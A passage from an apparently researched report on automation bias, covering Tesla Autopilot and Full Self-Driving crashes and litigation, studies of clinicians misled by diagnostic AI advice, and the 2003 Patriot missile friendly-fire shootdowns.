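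*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes a study by Nordhoff and colleagues of 103 users of Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving. Users reported that the steering-wheel check was easy to get around or misunderstand. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe conditions because they did not understand its limits.

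### The 2023 recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reviewed nearly a thousand crashes in which Autopilot had reportedly been in use and had enough data to analyse 467 of them. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged.

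In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars, acknowledging that, in some circumstances, the controls on Autopilot's steering feature "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". To fix this, it issued a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switches the feature on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came without training and that drivers could ignore some of its safety features.

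Drivers in Mueller's study, which used earlier software, learned to satisfy the alerts without watching the road more, so the remedy's more visible alerts might not help much. But the drivers clearly responded to the threat of losing Autopilot, so suspension could work if the car measured attention well enough to identify inattentive drivers. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, after cars with the update were involved in further crashes.

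### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, adds that Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car.

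McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and the case against Tesla went to trial in Miami in 2025. The plaintiffs argued that McGee's misuse of Autopilot was foreseeable. They said Tesla knew that drivers looked away, yet allowed Autopilot to operate on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers poorly, and named and publicized the system in ways that encouraged too much trust. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it.

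Tesla replied that it had told drivers, in its manual and on-screen messages, to keep their hands on the wheel and stay alert. McGee had accepted that he was responsible for driving safely, and he admitted fault from the start. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control and prevented Autopilot from braking for the junction. Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019, or at the time of the trial, would have prevented the crash.

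Tesla's strongest point is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, because this gives a cause of the crash that does not depend on complacency. A driver in an ordinary car can also drop his phone and reach for it with his foot on the pedal. The plaintiffs' best answer is that Autopilot affected the decision to reach, since a driver who thinks the car will stop has less reason to leave the phone on the floor. McGee's testimony supports this, but he gave it six years after the crash and had a reason to shift some of the blame to Tesla.

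Tesla's warnings show that it told drivers what to do but expected some of them to do otherwise. By 2019 the NTSB had investigated fatal crashes involving drivers who had not followed the warnings. The disagreement was therefore more about what else Tesla was obliged to do after warning drivers than about whether it could foresee their inattention.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Electrek reported that the judge, Beth Bloom, sanctioned Tesla in October for conduct in the case that she called "willful" and "deliberate".

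Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, which supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supports Tesla, argues in its summary, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), that punitive damages require reprehensible conduct and that the jury mainly blamed the driver.

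### Is supervised driving safer?

More broadly, Tesla argues that its systems prevent more crashes than they cause. In 2024 it reported about 7 million miles between crashes with Autopilot on, compared with about 700,000 for US driving as a whole. It counts a crash against Autopilot if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment. More recently, Tesla has claimed that Full Self-Driving is ten times safer than human drivers, and US senators have asked for proof, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026).

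Autopilot's crash rate is hard to compare with that of ordinary driving because people have mostly used Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose that every car, with or without automation, crashes once in 4 million miles on highways and once in 1 million miles elsewhere. These highways carry about a third of US traffic, so ordinary driving would average one crash in 1.3 million miles. If 95% of automated miles were on highways, automated driving would average one in about 3.5 million. It would look more than two and a half times as safe even though automation had prevented no crashes.

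Road type alone would not produce a tenfold difference in this example. But Teslas are also newer than the average car, their owners differ from the average driver, and drivers can switch the system off when conditions get difficult. Tesla counts crashes largely by whether airbags or similar devices deployed, whereas the national figure is based on police reports. The results also reflect the car and its driver together, so they cannot show how safe the car would be if the driver stopped watching.

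Comparisons that make Tesla look bad can have similar flaws. Mukherjee and colleagues cite an analysis by the car-search company iSeeCars that gave Tesla the highest fatal crash rate of any brand, 5.6 per billion miles. That rate covers all driving, whether or not automation was on.

Insurance researchers at IIHS tried to isolate the effect of partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars and found no added safety benefit, according to Auto Dealer Today. The cars were 5 to 11 years old, and IIHS acknowledged that newer systems might do better. Automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is near and otherwise leaves the driving to the driver, cuts rear-end crashes by about half, according to research that Mukherjee and colleagues cite.

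### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive on highways and city streets, where it handles turns and traffic lights, but the driver still has to supervise it. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars with the system after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, into traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua news agency report. The second investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall if NHTSA finds an unreasonable risk.

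In June 2026 NHTSA began investigating a crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. By then the agency had opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

Early reports that automation was "in use" can mislead in either direction. In July 2026 the NTSB confirmed that a driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that Tesla's own data showed driver assistance was engaged when a car crossed a median and killed a man. Tesla had redacted the data, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge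 what the system and the driver each did.

Automated driving may become harder to supervise as it improves. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* quotes Guy Mangiamele, who directs a vehicle-testing company and expects Full Self-Driving to make a mistake after perhaps 500 or 1,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with it would see 12 to 24 mistakes, with weeks of faultless driving between them.

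Carscoops also describes the crash of Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used the system for years. He bent down for his phone, wrongly believing that Full Self-Driving was on, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. The crew of the Manawanui made the opposite mistake about the mode, forgetting that their autopilot was on. Shanahan took full responsibility and said he had previously had "zero worries" at low speed. A count of crashes with the system engaged would exclude his, even though his long experience with the system probably contributed to it.

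### Keeping drivers engaged

Reagan's and Mueller's groups both favour stronger monitoring of drivers. A camera that follows the eyes or head would have caught the Tempe operator and most of the distracted Volvo drivers. A steering sensor can miss someone who reads a phone with one hand on the wheel. But a camera cannot detect whether a person looking at the road is thinking about it. Drivers might also learn the timing of its warnings, as they learned Autopilot's, though glancing up every few seconds would be more useful than nudging the wheel.

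A carmaker can also leave the driver more to do by letting her adjust the steering without switching the system off. Other systems switch off when she steers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that, in a survey of 1,260 owners, those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The lead researcher, Alexandra Mueller, suggested that drivers may be reluctant to intervene if they then have to switch the system back on every time. The survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and people who choose a Ford or a Nissan may differ from those who choose a Tesla. A road trial would be needed to show whether shared steering keeps drivers watching.

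## Diagnostic AI in medicine

A doctor who reads a scan with AI usually has more time than a driver, and she can examine the image herself before accepting the software's suggestion. Researchers can record her diagnosis before she sees the suggestion, then check whether wrong advice changes a right answer. In these experiments, wrong advice misleads many clinicians, including experienced ones. Yet in a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found more cancers than those who didn't, and raised no more false alarms.

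### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had made up the suggestions, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

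*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers did little better with wrong suggestions (24.8%). Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% with right suggestions to 45.5% with wrong ones.

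The early run of correct suggestions gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI. An AI that errs 30% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), so a radiologist who had agreed with all ten could reasonably conclude that this AI erred less often. Some of the later deference was therefore a sensible response to evidence the researchers had arranged. A real product could create the same false impression if it did well on a hospital's routine cases and was later used on a kind of patient it handled badly.

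The planted error rate of 30% is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, so the results do not show how often AI would mislead radiologists at work. That depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often a wrong suggestion misleads the reader, and the experiment measured only the second. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong. If that gap held everywhere, an AI that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would lead to about 18 fewer correct readings per 100 than an AI that was never wrong, and one that was wrong on 2% would lead to about one fewer.

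The gap might be different in clinical practice. Frequent AI mistakes can make radiologists more cautious, so each mistake might be more likely to mislead them when mistakes are rare. On the other hand, no patient depended on these readings, and radiologists might check more carefully when one does.

The experiment also compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, rather than comparing either with unaided reading. The difference between the two therefore combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Because the radiologists gave no answer before seeing the suggestion, it is impossible to tell which of them abandoned a correct judgement and which would have been wrong anyway.

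### Counting the answers that changed

A cleaner test is to record each clinician's own answer first, then count how many right answers become wrong after wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task, this time shown an AI's estimates. Their performance improved overall, but wrong advice overturned correct first assessments at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range of earlier medical studies. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

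Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. They call this anchoring, but it is not necessarily a mistake. If an expert says 40%, an equally accurate and independent adviser says 60%, and the expert settles on 50%, she has used the advice well. Anchoring becomes a problem when she gives the same weight to an estimate she could have recognised as wrong.

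*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of changed answers. In Sweden, 259 primary care doctors and medical students classified 21 photographs of children's eardrums as showing a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order with diagnoses from an invented AI, which was right on 18 and wrong on three.

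| AI's suggestion | First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Right | Wrong | 784 | 746 |

When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 174 of 322 right answers (54%). They also abandoned 284 of 3,132 right answers (9%) when the AI agreed with them, which gives a rough idea of how often people change their minds for no good reason. The 9% may be too high, because the paper reports higher accuracy with right suggestions than these counts imply. The three photographs with wrong suggestions were also harder, with 41% of first answers right, compared with 67% for the others. People would probably have changed their minds more often on those three anyway, but that seems unlikely to explain the difference between 9% and 54%.

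The 54% can be compared with the pathologists' 7% only if both rates have the same denominator. The 174 reversals counted in the 54% are 3% of all 5,439 answers in the eardrum experiment.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, also recorded the first answers of 94 student and qualified radiographers who judged X-rays of arms and hands. Participants then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis. The AI was a real system, but it was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers. These are net changes for each group, so if ten people switched to a wrong answer and eight to a right one, the result would show a loss of only two correct answers.

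The radiographers' and students' trust in the AI each fell by 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 5 over the study. Nobody told them the right diagnoses, so they must have judged the AI by its heatmaps and how often they disagreed with it. Their loss of trust may be one reason why wrong advice did less damage in this study than in the mammogram experiment, although the tasks were very different.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested how wrong advice from a language model affected physicians' diagnostic reasoning, but did not measure whether they changed their answers. In the trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.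 About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included planted errors, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Random assignment makes it likely that the bad advice caused the drop. But the trial cannot show how many physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis, because some may not have had one in mind before they read the advice.

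AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The additional misses are omission errors, and the comparison is strong because the same people read the same cases both ways. However, the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI mistakes.

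Some of what these experiments measure may have little to do with machines. In another study that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named. AI could still be a larger problem for a hospital than a mistaken colleague, because one system can give the same wrong advice to every doctor who uses it.

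### How AI can help on average and still cause errors

The eardrum experiment produced both a large benefit and a large amount of automation bias. Accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the AI, even though wrong suggestions overturned more than half of the right answers they contradicted. Let e be the share of cases on which the AI is wrong, g the gain in accuracy when it is right, and h the loss when it is wrong. Then:

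net change = (1 − e) × g − e × h

Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% when the AI was right and fell from 41% to 25% when it was wrong, so g and h were both 16 points. The AI was wrong on one photograph in seven. The net change is therefore 6/7 × 16 − 1/7 × 16, or about 11 points, which matches the overall result. Because g and h are equal, the AI would improve overall accuracy as long as it was right more than half the time.

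The formula counts every error equally, even though missing a cancer is worse than recalling a healthy woman for another scan. It also treats g and h as fixed, but people may check a very accurate AI less and so lose more when it fails.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from the Swedish breast-screening trial, MASAI, whose final results Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in *The Lancet*. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software scored each mammogram for risk and used the score to assign it to one radiologist or two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

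Sánchez reports that screening with AI in the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, were slightly less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), but the difference could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

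These results do not conflict with the eye-tracking study. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the AI flags 90 of them. The numbers in this example are invented, but they roughly reproduce the sensitivities in the two studies.

| | Cancers the AI flags (90) | Cancers the AI misses (10) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 67 | 7 | 74 |
| Radiologists with AI | 77 | 4 | 81 |

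With AI, the radiologists find seven more cancers overall. They also miss three that they would have found without it, because they search less carefully when the AI flags nothing. MASAI could not detect such losses, since each woman's mammogram went through only one of the two procedures. About 80 women in the AI group had interval cancers, and nobody knows whether a second reader, or a reader without AI, would have caught some of them.

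Clinicians can also follow AI too little. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the eardrum experiment, participants kept a wrong diagnosis in 746 of the 1,530 cases where the AI offered the right one.

Physicians benefit from AI advice only if they are willing to change their minds. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and let them revise their answers after advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, so the study shows the value of following good advice but did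 not test whether the physicians would have rejected bad advice.

### Colonoscopy after months with AI

Most of these experiments lasted one or two sessions. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a change over months. They studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible polyps on the colonoscopy screen. Doctors there still performed some colonoscopies without AI.

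The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Among 19 experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period.

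This was an observational study, and nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to start using AI. Sánchez lists seasonal variation, other changes over time and differences between patients as possible explanations for the fall in detection. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. A comparison with similar centres that had not yet introduced AI would have helped show whether detection was falling anyway.

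Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skills but become used to waiting for the software's highlights, and so searched less actively when it was off. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. The researchers' conclusion, which HMP Global Learning Network quotes, refers to a possible "negative effect on endoscopist behaviour".

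Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss in Norway. Their 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. The table shows the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
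| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. But the study does not rule out a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI also did not improve these doctors' detection while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

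The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors alternated between colonoscopies with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once doctors no longer have the AI. That would fit both results and point to a change in habits more than a loss of skill.

Other evidence is mostly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, and an accompanying editorial called the result *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. However, doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, linked training with AI to better colonoscopies later, but they studied only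 six doctors. None of these studies repeats the Polish design, so the Polish finding has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

A fall in detection without AI matters less if doctors nearly always have AI available. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Taking that gain and the Polish loss at face value, a hospital would have a higher overall detection rate if it used AI in more than about 30% of colonoscopies. But Pedersen and colleagues also cite studies of everyday practice in which AI did not improve detection by experienced doctors. A hospital with similar results would have no gain to offset the loss.

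### What clinicians and hospitals could foresee

A clinician can foresee that an AI will sometimes be wrong, but a wrong suggestion looks much like a right one, and her own doubt is only a limited guide to which is which. In the eardrum experiment, participants were less confident before they saw the AI on the photographs where it would mislead them (an average of 3.2 out of 6) than on the others (4.0). But people also need advice most when they are unsure. With the AI, participants' accuracy in recognising fluid behind the eardrum, which they found hardest, rose from 46% to 66%.

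Hospitals and manufacturers can compare an AI's output with what later happened to thousands of patients. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. A doctor who saw a few alerts a week could hardly have worked out the share of missed cases, because a missed case produces no alert, but a hospital could have calculated both figures from its own records.

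Hospitals can foresee that staff will follow some wrong advice, since experiments have shown this repeatedly. To estimate how often, they would need to test clinicians and the AI together, including on cases where the AI is known to fail. The accuracy of the AI alone does not measure how many of its errors clinicians will catch or how many new errors it will cause them to make.

Sánchez cites a September 2026 article in which the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol reported that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advised clinicians who accept or reject an AI's recommendation to record a reason other than the fact that the AI made it.

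### Remedies tested on clinicians

All 44 physicians in the Pakistan trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The course may have reduced the harm, but the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

Showing clinicians how an AI reached its answer has also had mixed results. The radiographers' accuracy on abnormal X-rays fell after they saw the heatmaps, then rose when they saw the AI's diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

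Another remedy is to have clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, which has reduced overreliance in laboratory studies outside medicine. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether the order mattered with 70 US physicians. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering and scored 85%. The other group scored 75% on its own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The difference between the final scores was not statistically significant.

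On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. This does not show that having physicians answer first is a bad safeguard, because the AI alone scored close to 90%, and any arrangement that made physicians follow it more would tend to raise their scores. The researchers also planted no errors, and answering first should help most when the AI is wrong. Among physicians who answered first, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI and fell in 12.

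The trial also found that the AI's second opinion, though meant to be independent, tended to repeat the physician's answers, which the software had received along with the case. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. Like the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty, such agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. A hospital could avoid the problem by withholding the physician's answer until the AI has produced its own.

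Giving a first reading before seeing the AI's answer does not entirely prevent automation bias. Participants in the eardrum experiment had all given their own diagnosis minutes earlier, and they still abandoned more than half of their right answers when the AI disagreed. They might have done worse without a first reading, but the experiment had no group that skipped it. A trial could settle this by planting errors in the AI's answers and randomly assigning clinicians to give their own answer before or after seeing them. Meanwhile, a hospital that keeps clinicians' first readings can count how often they change a right answer after seeing the AI's.

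*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a remedy. In this trial, 72 physicians received six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which were seriously wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light showing each recommendation's average rating from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

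The researchers call this a nudge, but the traffic light also gave physicians new evidence about which recommendations to doubt. The light would be less useful if the models tended to make the same mistakes. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The traffic light would also face the base-rate problem in ordinary use. Suppose it turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 90% of red lights are justified. If only 2% of recommendations are wrong, about 16% of red lights are justified, and a physician would have to check about six of them to find one real error. She might then start to discount them, as the cry-wolf effect predicts.

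## Military identification and targeting: from Patriot in 2003 to Iran in 2026

The crew of an air-defence battery may have less than a minute to decide whether a symbol on a screen is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system reported incoming missiles. Newer disputes concern software that helps choose targets on the ground, where planners may have days to check them. Official inquiries examined the Patriot shootdowns in detail, but much of what the public knows about the newer cases comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

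### From radar echo to firing decision

An air-defence radar sends out pulses and times their echoes. An echo that returns after 0.4 milliseconds comes from an object 60 km away, since the pulse travels there and back at 300,000 km a second. A computer links successive echoes that could come from the same moving object into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and course.

The computer then classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and path with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed or the battery may lack the right code.

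*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a target but does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who does nothing allows the launch.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where it is far more likely to misclassify what it detects.

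### The Tornado

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

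The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which traced the accident to several failures. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its own base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

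Identification failed on both sides. The Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power, and the cockpit did not display the fault. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

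The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about the other aircraft around them. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

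The British board says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an assessment for the US Army, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time since the track first appeared and the time left after it was classified. Ten seconds would not have been enough to ask by radio whether friendly aircraft were landing, though a minute might have been.

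Hawley's 2007 report attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias, which it defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. The Tornado is a doubtful case under the stricter definition, which requires available contrary evidence, because the Patriot crew made the one identification check their equipment allowed and the result agreed with the system. Jovchevski and colleagues, who also cite the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias, write that operators had noticed incorrect displays, but the British board's summary mentions no such warning before the Tornado's loss.

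US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and blamed the misidentification on the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board's wider list of causes is more useful for judging foreseeability, because the army had chosen the criteria and training and decided to operate without full communications before the Tornado took off.

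### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights over 30 days. In the same period, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or casualties, and two friendly aircraft. The mistaken engagements made up 18% of the 11 total, but occurred only about once per 20,000 friendly flights. As with any alarm for a rare hazard, a very low error rate still produced a substantial share of false alarms.

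The type of alarm that led to the Tornado being shot down was even less likely to be real, since none of the nine real targets was an anti-radiation missile. Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery for every such missile, and that 1% of them fail to answer an IFF query. For every missile, ten friendly aircraft will then fail to answer. The track's path could still suggest a missile, but only if friendly aircraft rarely flew that path, and the Tornado was following the published procedure for returning to its base.

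The Defense Science Board noted that a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation, because people could not keep up, and it did not regard trust in the software as foolish in itself. But the army used automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack, in skies full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

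### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In early April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Standby was all that had been preventing an automatic launch, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which searches for its target as it gets close, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

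The false track came from radar interference. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks", the trajectories of missiles that weren't there. Investigators found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Their agreement was poor confirmation if the same interference had misled them all, just as the Royal Majesty's hourly plots were poor confirmation of its position because they all relied on a single receiver.

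An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, because it thought the available evidence would have justified aborting it. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight bias. The officer's order is better described as mode confusion, since he did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. Belief in the false track would count as automation bias only if someone could have checked it in time, and Hawley and the army board disagree about whether anyone could have.

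Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

### What the army knew before the war

The battery crews had little chance of foreseeing these particular errors, because the army had not told them what its tests had found. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and, according to Ding, had revealed the specific danger of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Hawley's 2007 report says that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and that the findings did not reach operators' training or procedures.

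The encrypted IFF system had also performed badly in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board wrote that it remained "puzzled" that a lasting fix had never attracted enough support. Pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

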